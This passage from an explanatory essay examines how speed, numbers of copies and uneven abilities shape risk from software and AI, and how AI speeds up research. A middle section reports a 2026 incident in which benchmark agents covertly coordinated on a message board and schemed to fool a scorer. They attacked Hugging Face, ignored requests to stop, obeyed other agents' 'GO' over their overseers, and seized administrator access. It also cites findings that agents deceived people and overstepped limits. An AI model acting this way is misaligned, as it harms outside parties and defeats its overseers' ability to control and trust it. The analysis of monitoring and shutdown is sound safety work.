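If a system runs n copies, and each makes r attempts an hour for the T hours until the defence shuts them all out, it can expect n × r × T × p successes, where p is the chance of success on each attempt. Suppose a human expert makes one attempt an hour and succeeds once in 100 attempts. The expert can expect 0.24 successes in a day. A clumsy program succeeds only once in a million attempts, but it runs in 1,000 copies that each make 1,000 attempts an hour. It can expect 24 successes in the same day, a hundred times as many.

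Because the formula multiplies its terms, a high value for one term can make up for a low value for another, but not for a zero. A system with no access to the target can't make any real attempts, however many copies it has. The target can also limit the number of attempts so that speed and extra copies don't help and only skill matters. If it locks everyone out after ten failures, the expert still has nearly a 10 per cent chance of getting in, while the program's chance falls to about 1 in 100,000.

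Speed also can't replace missing information. *Don't Fear the Reaper* treats hacking and social manipulation partly as problems of prediction, and considers how a system could get better at predicting. It could calculate more accurately until its calculations were perfect, and faster until it reached the limit of its hardware. It has no intelligent way to improve its starting assumptions alone, because it has them before it learns anything. Its remaining option is better data, which has to come from outside. A fast system that knows nothing about a bank's software couldn't find out what the software does, however long it thought about it. The paper concludes that fears of runaway self-improvement are misplaced. But the need for outside data offers little protection against a system with a network connection, which can collect the data it lacks.

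### Growth during the response time

Some threats multiply while the defence is getting ready. If a threat doubles every d seconds and the defence takes T seconds to act, the threat doubles T/d times first, growing by a factor of 2^(T/d). Its growth therefore depends on the ratio of the two times, as three examples show.

| | Doubling time | Growth in one minute | Growth in one hour | Growth in one day |
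|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer, a computer worm of 2003 | 8.5 seconds | 133 times | Runs out of targets | Runs out of targets |
| Code Red, a computer worm of 2001 | 37 minutes | 1.02 times | 3.1 times | Runs out of targets |
| An imaginary disease | 3 days | Almost none | 1.01 times | 1.26 times |

An hour's delay would matter a great deal with Slammer but little with the disease. Even so, the disease would grow about a thousandfold in a month, and a vaccine takes much longer to develop, so a slow threat can also spread widely before a defence is ready.

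Halving the response time reduces a threat's growth factor to its square root, so a threat that would have grown 10,000 times grows only 100 times. Starting with a thousand copies instead of one puts the threat about ten doublings ahead, which would have saved Slammer 85 seconds.

Slammer was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It used a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Microsoft had published a fix six months earlier, but many owners hadn't installed it. The worm picked internet addresses at random and sent each one a copy of itself. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that it began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January and infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. NANOG's *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* (2003), an early announcement of the same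 analysis, puts the number of infected machines at 75,000 or more.

The formula describes only the start of the worm's spread. At 8.5 seconds per doubling, one infected machine would become 75,000 in about two minutes and 20 seconds, and more than 10²¹ after ten minutes, which is far more machines than exist. Slammer slowed down because after about three minutes it was sending out 55 million copies a second, and parts of the network had no capacity left to carry them. As it spread, more of the random addresses it tried also belonged to machines it had already infected.

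The Slammer worm caused flight cancellations and cash machine failures by clogging networks and disabling database servers, though it had no instructions to destroy anything. *Inside the Slammer Worm*, by Moore, Paxson and colleagues, concludes that the worm spread too fast for people to respond effectively.

Other harm accumulates at a steady rate. On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital began using new software to handle orders from small investors. A technician had failed to copy the new program to one of eight servers, according to an October 2013 order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator. Incoming orders set off an old function on that server, which kept sending trades to the market without registering that it had already filled the customers' requests. In 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in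 154 stocks, about 1,500 trades a second. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

If Knight had responded in half the time, it would have lost roughly half as much. But its staff didn't know what was wrong. Before the market opened, Knight's computers had sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, and nobody acted on them. During the 45 minutes, the staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which set off the old function on those servers too. At the start, a single copy of the faulty program could do harm because it had direct access to the stock market and a large firm's money.

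Neither Slammer nor Knight's software had a mind or goals, and people supplied every condition that made them dangerous. Slammer could enter a computer in only one way, so installing Microsoft's fix protected the computer from it permanently. A goal-seeking system can try another route when one fails. It can also look for what it lacks, such as access, information or help from other copies, so blocking one method may only delay it.

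### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could break into software. It launched tens of thousands of AI agents, each a copy of a model that works through a task with computer tools. Each agent had to retrieve a secret piece of data by using a specified security flaw, and was supposed to work alone and without open internet access.

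Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the fullest outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and they spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent took part. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and about 5 per cent on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

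Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the permitted way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up on them, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the secret data without breaking in as instructed. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the data, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it.

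Hugging Face believes the intruder attacked it to "steal the test solutions", as quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Wijk and colleagues think the main aim was instead to learn how the scorer worked, since many agents had already decided that their tasks were impossible. They had better evidence than Hugging Face because they could read the agents' written reasoning as well as the record of their actions. But there was so much material that they relied heavily on other AI agents to analyse it, and they warn that those analyses may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the attack was.

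Neither report compares the agents with a human team on the same job, but the incident and other tests suggest a very uneven set of abilities. The agents were better than a skilled person at working fast for days without a break, and at sharing what they found with hundreds of others. They were also strong at finding security holes, discovering several that nobody had known about and combining them to reach deep into two companies' systems. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the best agents of February and March 2026 could already finish software projects that take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, at stealth and at anticipating an opponent.

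The July agents showed the same weaknesses. They got in one another's way and ignored requests to stop. One agent wrote that it should not harm a real company's systems, and then carried on because another agent had posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol also made errors of judgement when they used it to analyse the records, errors that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would mostly have avoided.

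The agents' worst mistake was misunderstanding the scorer. OpenAI's version didn't check how an agent had obtained the data, so most of them already had data that would have earned full marks. OpenAI writes that the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score". A better understanding of their situation would have removed their main reason for attacking Hugging Face, so their poor understanding helped to cause the harm, even though people often assume that poor understanding makes a system safer.

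All five conditions were present. The agents had a relevant skill, many copies and access to networks, Hugging Face had no remedy for flaws it didn't know about, and the defence was slow. The message board went up on 8 July and the agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, but OpenAI's security alarm didn't go off until 19 July. An internal team had noticed agents using an earlier board in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know how important this was. Their repairs happened to wipe that board, and the agents built a new one as soon as testing resumed.

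### Critch's slow-motion video

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, thinks speed alone is a good reason to worry. In *Slow Motion Videos as AI Risk Intuition Pumps* (2022), he writes that when he told people a story about how AI might destroy humanity, they thought of a way to prevent that particular scenario and stopped worrying. He now likes to begin with a video of people slowed down about a hundred times, so that they hardly seem to move. Like Bostrom, he compares the speed of transistors with that of neurons, and he thinks digital minds might eventually run ten million times faster than ours. At that speed, one second would feel like nearly four months to them, and we would seem as still as plants or rocks. Critch points out that this applies whether one system makes all the decisions or a whole economy of them does.

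Like Vinge's story of the confined fast mind, the video helps us imagine a defender who is too slow, but it doesn't show that the fast side can do harm. A sped-up squirrel would also see us as statues, and we would have little to fear from it. Critch assumes great ability as well as speed, since his digital minds can run an economy.

The factor of ten million also compares parts rather than minds. An AI model performs a huge number of operations to produce one word, so the speed of its transistors doesn't make it think ten million times faster than a person. In the statement that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face reports recovering about 17,600 actions from four and a half days of the attack, which is fewer than three a minute across hundreds of agents. The true number was probably higher, but the attack seems to have depended more on the number of agents and their persistence than on any enormous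 difference in speed.

Speed of thought matters less in the physical world. Sotos imagines a machine that becomes superintelligent in minutes and immediately devises a perfect plan, but the plan requires billions of doses of a virus or transmitters all over the world. Making and moving them would take time, which people could use to stop the machine. Trading and computer networks have no such delay, so a speed advantage is most dangerous there.

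Defenders can use fast machines too. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI helped the company analyse the attack in hours rather than the usual days. Its staff first tried leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. This briefly slowed the defence, and the staff switched to an open model, GLM-5.2.

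### People with savant software

Sotos argues that we should worry less about superintelligence and more about savant software, which is far better than people at one or a few tasks. The software doesn't need its own goals, plans or way to act, because a malicious person can supply them. He thinks biotechnology is the most dangerous case. Designing a harmful microbe requires searching an enormous number of possibilities, and software that narrows the search would let more people do it.

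He supports this with a calculation. Suppose N people could each end civilisation, and each has a small chance P of doing so in any year. The number of years civilisation has an even chance of surviving is then roughly:

median survival = 0.693 / (N × P)

If 3,000 people each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a disaster, the median time until one occurs is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence exactly as dangerous as one of these people shortens the median by only 28 days. With 30,000 people, the median is 23 years, and one more equally dangerous agent shortens it by less than seven hours. Savant software that made ten times as many people capable of causing a disaster would have a far larger effect than adding one such agent, cutting the median from 231 years to 23.

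A hostile superintelligence could be more dangerous than one biologist. Sotos considers one with a 5 per cent chance of ending civilisation each year, which makes it as dangerous as about 50,000 people capable of doing so. In a world with 3,000 such people, adding it would reduce the median time until civilisation ends from 231 years to about 13. The superintelligence makes little difference only if a very large number of people are already capable. With 180,000 of them, the median is 3.8 years without it and about 3 years with it.

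The 180,000 figure is roughly the number of people who published at least five papers involving genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. Sotos uses it as a very rough stand-in for the number who could cause a civilisation-ending plague, and admits that this is speculative. On his numbers, civilisation had about a 40 per cent chance of surviving the five years since he wrote, so its survival is only weak evidence against them. The one-in-a-million chance is also a guess, and the calculation is based on everyone acting independently.

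Sotos's argument about savant software doesn't depend on these exact figures. A tool that gives one missing ability to people who already have the others can be dangerous without understanding anything else. Sotos also expects such a tool to exist before a superintelligence, which by definition needs the same skill plus many more. This is a persuasive reason to deal with savant software first, but a less persuasive one to ignore superintelligence, which might find ways to do harm that no person could, with or without software.

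### Does lasting harm need planning and an understanding of people?

When nobody is directing a system, it needs more abilities of its own. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), describes three properties that would make an AI system capable of seeking power over people:

- Advanced capability: it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power today, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy.
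- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness: its model represents reasonably accurately what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the environment.

A system could meet Carlsmith's definition and still be unable to make coffee or appreciate a poem, because the definition doesn't require human-level ability at everything. But a sped-up dog would not have any of its three properties to the required degree, and Slammer did not either.

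The July agents clearly made plans, and their hacking may have been good enough for the first property. Their strategic awareness was much more limited. They collected passwords and administrator rights to help them pass a test whose rules they had misunderstood. METR reviewed agents from earlier in the year and found that they often deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power.

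*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that having one ability doesn't guarantee having the others. Bostrom writes that a superintelligence would soon acquire "superpowers" in areas such as strategy, social manipulation, hacking and technology research. The critique replies that he sometimes uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction and planning, and that a machine with only this skill might never learn to handle language well or manipulate people. Taking and keeping control of a country would require several of these abilities together, because millions of people would resist in ways no fixed program could foresee.

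This objection works against a narrow system that tries to seize power by itself. It is weaker against uneven systems whose developers train them directly in many skills, since nobody then has to assume that one skill produces the rest. It also doesn't apply to every kind of lasting harm. A system has to keep outwitting its opponents to hold power, but even a brief process can do permanent damage. Knight Capital's program couldn't plan or understand what a company was, yet within a year a competitor had taken Knight over. Similarly, a disease can kill people without understanding anything about them.

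### Can people switch it off?

A fast system's speed may not matter much if people can stop it whenever they like, but to do that they have to notice it, know what to stop and control every machine it runs on. Knight owned all the servers involved, and its staff still took 45 minutes to stop the system. Restarting a computer removed Slammer from its memory, but an unprotected machine could be reinfected at once, and thousands of separate organisations owned the infected machines.

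METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) partly supports the objection. It examined whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but that a company that made a serious effort to shut it down would have succeeded. METR expected this to change considerably within months as the models improved.

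The July attack happened four months after that assessment period. People had some success when they intervened. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access to its systems on 13 July, but the agents then turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI began stopping the remaining tests on 19 July, eight days after the first break-in, and the shutdown worked.

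OpenAI believes that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. But it improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so they may do less well on a new kind of incident. Under its new rules, OpenAI expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

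By the response-window formula, half an hour is short enough for a threat that doubles every few hours, since it would grow by less than a fifth in that time. A threat that doubles every minute would double 30 times, growing about a billionfold. OpenAI eventually wants machines to shut down severe cases without waiting for people. That would close most of the gap in speed, but automatic systems can also make mistakes like the one at Knight, where a mistaken attempt to stop the problem made it worse.

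### Weaknesses that others can exploit

An uneven system may also have blind spots that an opponent can exploit. The best evidence comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, first published in 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, a program that plays better than any person. They trained a second program only to beat KataGo, through many practice games against a fixed copy. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

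The second program is bad at Go, and human amateurs can beat it. It wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then slowly surrounding the ring. KataGo doesn't react to the danger until it is too late, although a decent human player would see it coming. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help. Giving KataGo more time for each move made the attack less effective but didn't remove the weakness.

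Repairing this weakness has proved difficult. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, some of which resisted the original attack. Newly trained attackers still won 91 per cent of games against a version of KataGo that had practised on positions from the attack, 81 per cent against a version that had trained repeatedly against new attackers, and 78 per cent against a program with a different kind of neural network. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring.

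So a system can be better than every human at a task and still have a weakness that simple play can exploit. But people could not count on defending themselves this way. Wang and colleagues could play against KataGo as often as they liked, and losing had no consequences. The weakness went unnoticed for about three years after KataGo became available in 2019. Defenders facing a new system in the middle of an attack would have neither the practice nor the time to find such a weakness.

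The weakness also has to affect what the system is doing. KataGo plays as well as ever unless an opponent steers the game towards its blind spot. The July agents were too ready to obey messages from one another, and a defender who had found the board in time might have sent them false instructions. Slammer's method of choosing random addresses contained mistakes that kept individual copies from reaching large parts of the internet, but other copies covered the gaps, and the worm had infected most of its targets before anyone could study it.

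## How systems below human level could speed up research

A research project is a series of tasks. Someone has an idea, designs a way to test it, writes the code or builds the apparatus, runs the experiment, analyses the results and judges what they are worth. A system that is very bad at most of these tasks can still shorten the project a lot if it is very good at one that takes a long time.

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and a system can do some of the tasks 100 times faster than a person:

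| Task | Person alone | System does the coding | System does design, coding and analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having the idea | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Designing the test | 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Coding | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Running the experiment | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Analysing the results | 20 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Judging their worth | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total days | 100 | 50.5 | 20.8 |

A system that can only write code nearly halves the time the project takes. If it can also handle design and analysis, the project finishes almost five times as fast, even though the system doesn't come up with ideas or judge whether the result is interesting.

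### Amdahl's law and weak links

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that the part of a job that stays slow limits the gain from speeding up the rest. His law is usually written like this:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the work that gets faster, and s is how many times faster it gets. If 80 per cent of the work goes 100 times faster, the overall speed-up is 1 / (0.2 + 0.008), or 4.8. Making that 80 per cent go 1,000 times faster raises the overall speed-up only to 4.98, and no further increase in speed can take it past 5. If the system instead makes 90 per cent of the work go 100 times faster, the overall speed-up is 9.2. Once a system is very fast at its current tasks, extending it to new ones helps far more than making it faster at the old ones.

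The law assumes that the system's work is as good as a person's. If someone needs 15 days to check the system's code, the coding-only project takes 65.5 days instead of 50.5.

Economists have a related idea called the weak-link or O-ring theory, after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied it to AI. Their result, according to *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), is that completely automating some tasks brings only a limited gain in output if those tasks and the remaining ones are complements. Complements are useful mainly together, like left and right shoes.

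The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is zero for shoes and very high for two brands of petrol. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25 for AI output and human effort in software. If we give the two equal weight, which is a simplification, that value leads to this formula:

output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

A is the AI's contribution and H is human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling A raises output by 21 per cent. Increasing A tenfold raises output by about 26 per cent, and the gain still rounds to 26 per cent if A grows without limit.

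This limit is much stricter than Amdahl's law, under which output would double if half the work became instant. Amdahl's law assumes people spend the time they save on the remaining tasks, while H stays fixed in this formula. A company can therefore partly overcome this limit by retraining its programmers as code reviewers, though probably not quickly.

### Experiments that take their own time

Some of the slow tasks are slow because they depend on natural processes that take time. In 2008 Kevin Kelly, who later argued against the idea that intelligence is a single scale, criticised what he called "thinkism", the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems by thought alone. He argued that nobody can work out how a cell ages just by reading and thinking about all the existing papers. Someone has to run experiments, and the cell's metabolism limits how fast they can go. Physicists a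 thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Simulations can run faster than the things they simulate, but researchers have to test them against the real thing, which takes ordinary time.

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, lists four ways to speed up experiments: do each one faster, get more out of each, run many at once, and choose better ones. It points out that the ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to build a hot-air balloon except the idea. They needed no further data, yet no hot-air balloon is known to have flown until 1783. Its other main example is the Second World War, when radar, jets, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers arrived within six years. *Think Twice* offers a guess, which it calls subjective, that innovation ran three or four times faster than before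 the war.

Neither example shows much that a limited system could do, because the balloon needed insight and the wartime research needed enormous budgets and many of the world's best scientists. Running experiments in parallel is easier to automate, and robots already test large numbers of chemicals at once. But it doesn't help when each experiment depends on the one before. If a treatment needs ten rounds of testing and each takes six months, a thousand parallel laboratories will still need five years. Choosing experiments well enough to finish in four rounds would cut that to two years. So the most valuable help would be good predictions about which experiments to run, which a narrow system can sometimes make.

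### AlphaFold

The best-known example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the body. Finding one shape in the laboratory often took months or years. In 2020 DeepMind entered the second version of AlphaFold in a contest to predict shapes that laboratories had found but not yet published, and many of its predictions were about as accurate as the laboratory results. By July 2022 DeepMind had released predictions for about 200 million proteins, roughly a thousand times as many as laboratories had solved in half a century. Two of AlphaFold's makers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

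AlphaFold can't read a paper or suggest a disease to study, so it is far below human level in any general sense. It learned from well over 100,000 protein shapes that people had worked out by experiment, and other fields may not have such a collection.

Even an excellent prediction speeds up only the part of a project that needs it. Suppose a new drug takes 12 years to develop, including one year to find the shape of the protein it acts on. If AlphaFold found the shape instantly, the drug would still take 11 years, a speed-up of 1.09 times, because the trials on patients would take as long as before. AlphaFold has probably mattered more by making possible projects that nobody would have started when finding each shape took years. Amdahl's law doesn't measure this benefit, since it compares two ways of doing the same job.

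### AlphaEvolve and its successors

AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, searches for better computer programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how it works:

1. The user supplies an evaluator, which is a piece of code that gives any proposed program a score.
2. A language model takes some of the best programs found so far and alters them.
3. The evaluator scores the new programs.
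4. The cycle repeats, with the high scorers as the usual starting points for further changes.

Speed helps most in this kind of search, because the evaluator detects partial success and the system keeps it. The language model's changes are also much better than random mutations, though it doesn't have to predict which of them will work.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports the company's own figures for its system of the same name. The system discovered a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources worldwide. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known solution in about 75 per cent of cases and beat it in 20 per cent. It also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, improving on a method from 1969.

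AlphaEvolve came closest to self-improvement when it sped up the training of Gemini, the family of language models it runs on. It made one heavily used piece of Gemini's code, called a kernel, 23 per cent faster, which shortened training by 1 per cent. By Amdahl's law, the kernel must have accounted for only about 5 per cent of the training time, so even an infinitely fast kernel could have saved no more than that. AlphaEvolve found the improvement in days of automated experiments, work that would have taken engineers weeks.

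Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update a year later, reports that the system is used more widely and is now a regular tool in the design of Google's AI chips. In two days, AlphaEvolve found better rules for deciding which data a computer should keep in fast memory, a job that used to take people months. It also improved a program that corrects errors in DNA sequences, cutting mistakes in detecting genetic variants by 30 per cent. In a power-grid problem, it raised the share of cases in which an AI model found a workable solution from 14 to over 88 per cent. These are again the company's figures, and an announcement of successes doesn't include the searches that found nothing.

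*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several similar systems from other groups, all from 2026. Andrej Karpathy's Autoresearch repeatedly edits the training code of a small language model and tests the result. The company Prime Intellect reports that its agents beat a human baseline at training a small model quickly. AIDE² improves the tools and instructions that an automated experimenter uses. All of these systems depend on an automatic score.

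Writing the scoring code can be the hard part. Google DeepMind says its team set up most of the mathematics problems in hours. But according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering hidden constraints and learning which scores would steer it towards valid solutions. Both accounts are plausible, because a mathematical problem often comes with an obvious score, such as the number of spheres that fit around another, while many scientific questions don't. For those questions, a person has to decide what counts as a good solution before the fast search can begin.

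### Measured bottlenecks in software

Demirer and colleagues measured how much of a speed-up in coding remains by the end of a project. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and used Microsoft's records to see when each began using AI tools. They matched each developer with someone who had been similarly active a year earlier, before the tools were so common. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

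| Measure | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (numbered versions for users) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the human work that remains, such as reviewing changes and preparing a launch. They also found that the number of new apps grew across four large marketplaces, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months didn't grow in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them, and we can't tell which from the data.

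The study can judge quality only indirectly, and it leaves out software that companies write for their own use. People may also adopt a new tool just as they start a busy period, which would make the tool look better than it is. Demirer and colleagues checked for this bias by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI. The bias would also be unlikely to explain why the gain shrinks at almost every later stage.

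Anthropic has met the same bottleneck. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review now limits the company's work as its model Claude writes more of the code. Anthropic calls this a textbook example of Amdahl's law. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that the company thinks it is heading towards a future in which people still set the direction and 100 of them do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Under Amdahl's law, even a hundredfold speed-up requires that the work left to people be no more than 1 per cent of the original total, and review alone probably takes more than that at present.

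### Agents that could do the engineering but not the research

Kirgis and colleagues tested the whole chain at once. They found two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. They gave each paper's central question to an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful processors. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data fed to a certain kind of model no longer resembles the data it learned from. One of each paper's authors then reviewed the agent's paper on the conference's scale, where 1 is a strong reject and 6 is a strong accept.

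The agents' papers scored 2 and 1, but the agents did nearly all of the engineering themselves. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. People patched one software bug, extended the deadline and asked for a more readable rewrite. The engineering went better than most experts had predicted. Before the test, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

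The agents' main weakness was judgement. Both began with sensible hypotheses, similar to those of the original authors, but dropped them after small, inconclusive tests. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Neither spent even half of its budget for model use. The agents could ask another copy of the model to review their drafts, and in fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although the reviews had raised many of the faults that human experts later found. The reviews mixed serious faults with minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight.

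Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work. They had also spent months on their own answers to the same questions and might have preferred their own approach. But the scores were too low for a mild bias to explain, and nearly all the same failures occurred when one test was repeated with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models may do better. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge they don't know how much progress in AI depends on open-ended questions like these. If most of it comes from improving known scores, systems like AlphaEvolve could contribute a great deal without the judgement these agents lacked.

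Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which a system must reproduce the results of a published paper from its code and data. Scores rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. Reproducing a paper takes a lot of engineering, but someone else has already chosen the question and judged the answer worth publishing.

### When gains feed on themselves

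AI research differs from research on drugs or bridges because the AI it produces can help with the next round. In Good's argument, a machine needs only skill at designing machines to produce a better one, and *Don't Fear the Reaper* makes a similar point against Bostrom. So a machine could be useless at medicine and diplomacy and still start an intelligence explosion.

That skill alone doesn't guarantee faster and faster progress, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. *Don't Fear the Reaper* uses Bostrom's model, in which the rate of improvement equals the effort put in divided by the system's resistance to being improved. Suppose a system at level 10 puts in enough effort to gain one level a year. At level 100, with ten times the effort and the same resistance, it gains ten levels a year, and growth is exponential. But if the resistance has also grown tenfold, it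 still gains one level a year. The easy discoveries usually come first, so there is good reason to expect some increase in resistance, but the paper doesn't measure how fast it rises.

In a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson turned this into a condition that researchers can try to measure. It uses r, the number of times capability doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and doubling their capability doubles the research they do each month. If r is 2, each doubling of capability takes about 1.4 times as much research as the one before, but the systems work twice as fast, so they finish in about 0.7 times as long. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much research as the one before, so it takes twice as long even at the higher speed.

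| Months for each doubling | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 | 34 |
| r = 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 60 |
| r = 0.5 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 | 372 |

Five doublings, which make the systems 32 times as capable, take under three years if r is 2, five years if r is 1 and 31 years if r is 0.5. If r stayed at 2, the intervals would shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. That can't happen, so r would have to fall at some point as the systems approached physical limits. Values just above 1 shorten the intervals much less. If r is 1.2, the fifth doubling still takes between seven and eight months.

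Chalmers raised the same question when he asked whether improvements would grow in proportion or shrink each time. The advantage of r is that researchers can estimate it from past progress.

### Are the loops strong enough yet?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, drop the assumption that more capable systems bring equally more research. Their condition for "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning progress that would speed up even if companies added no more staff or computing power, multiplies three quantities:

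return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to better algorithms > 1

The return to research is the same quantity as r. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it by comparing how fast algorithms improve with how fast research effort grows. Algorithms have improved about threefold a year, meaning that reaching a given capability takes a third of the computing power it took the year before. Research effort, counting people and computers, has also grown about threefold a year, so the return is about 1.

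Doubling algorithmic efficiency is estimated to add about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the feedback loop between AI capability and research to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort, an increase of roughly 15 per cent per point.

To estimate how much each point now adds, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When the older model came out, there was no clear evidence that AI helped engineers. More recently, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Fourfold growth over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, well short of 15. Multiplying everything together gives a loop strength of about 0.56, but acceleration needs more than 1. If that figure stayed the same and nobody added people or computers, each doubling of efficiency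 would take about a third longer than the last. Companies have kept adding both, so progress has not slowed like that.

These numbers could easily be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because people are poor judges of their own productivity. Respondents to a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain over 16 points would be only about 4 per cent per point. Faster engineering also speeds up only part of research.

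But an average can hide a recent rise. If the first 12 points doubled productivity and the last four doubled it again, the average would still be 9 per cent a point, but each of the last four would have added about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. The return to research is also uncertain. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would raise the return to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent a point, which the 9 per cent average already exceeds. Their conclusion that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining is reasonable, but it depends on choosing among estimates that differ by more than the gap they found.

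AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. This is real self-improvement, but it is a small fraction of a year's ordinary progress, which triples efficiency and is equivalent to about 110 such reductions.

Companies' own measures of AI's contribution are hard to translate into gains in research output. Cunningham and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that its engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. On GitHub, a seventeenfold rise in lines of code accompanied a 30 per cent rise in releases, so the eightfold figure may correspond to a modest gain in output. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing spent on AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months. This shows that the company finds the tools valuable, but it measures an input to research rather than its output, and the starting share may have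 been tiny.

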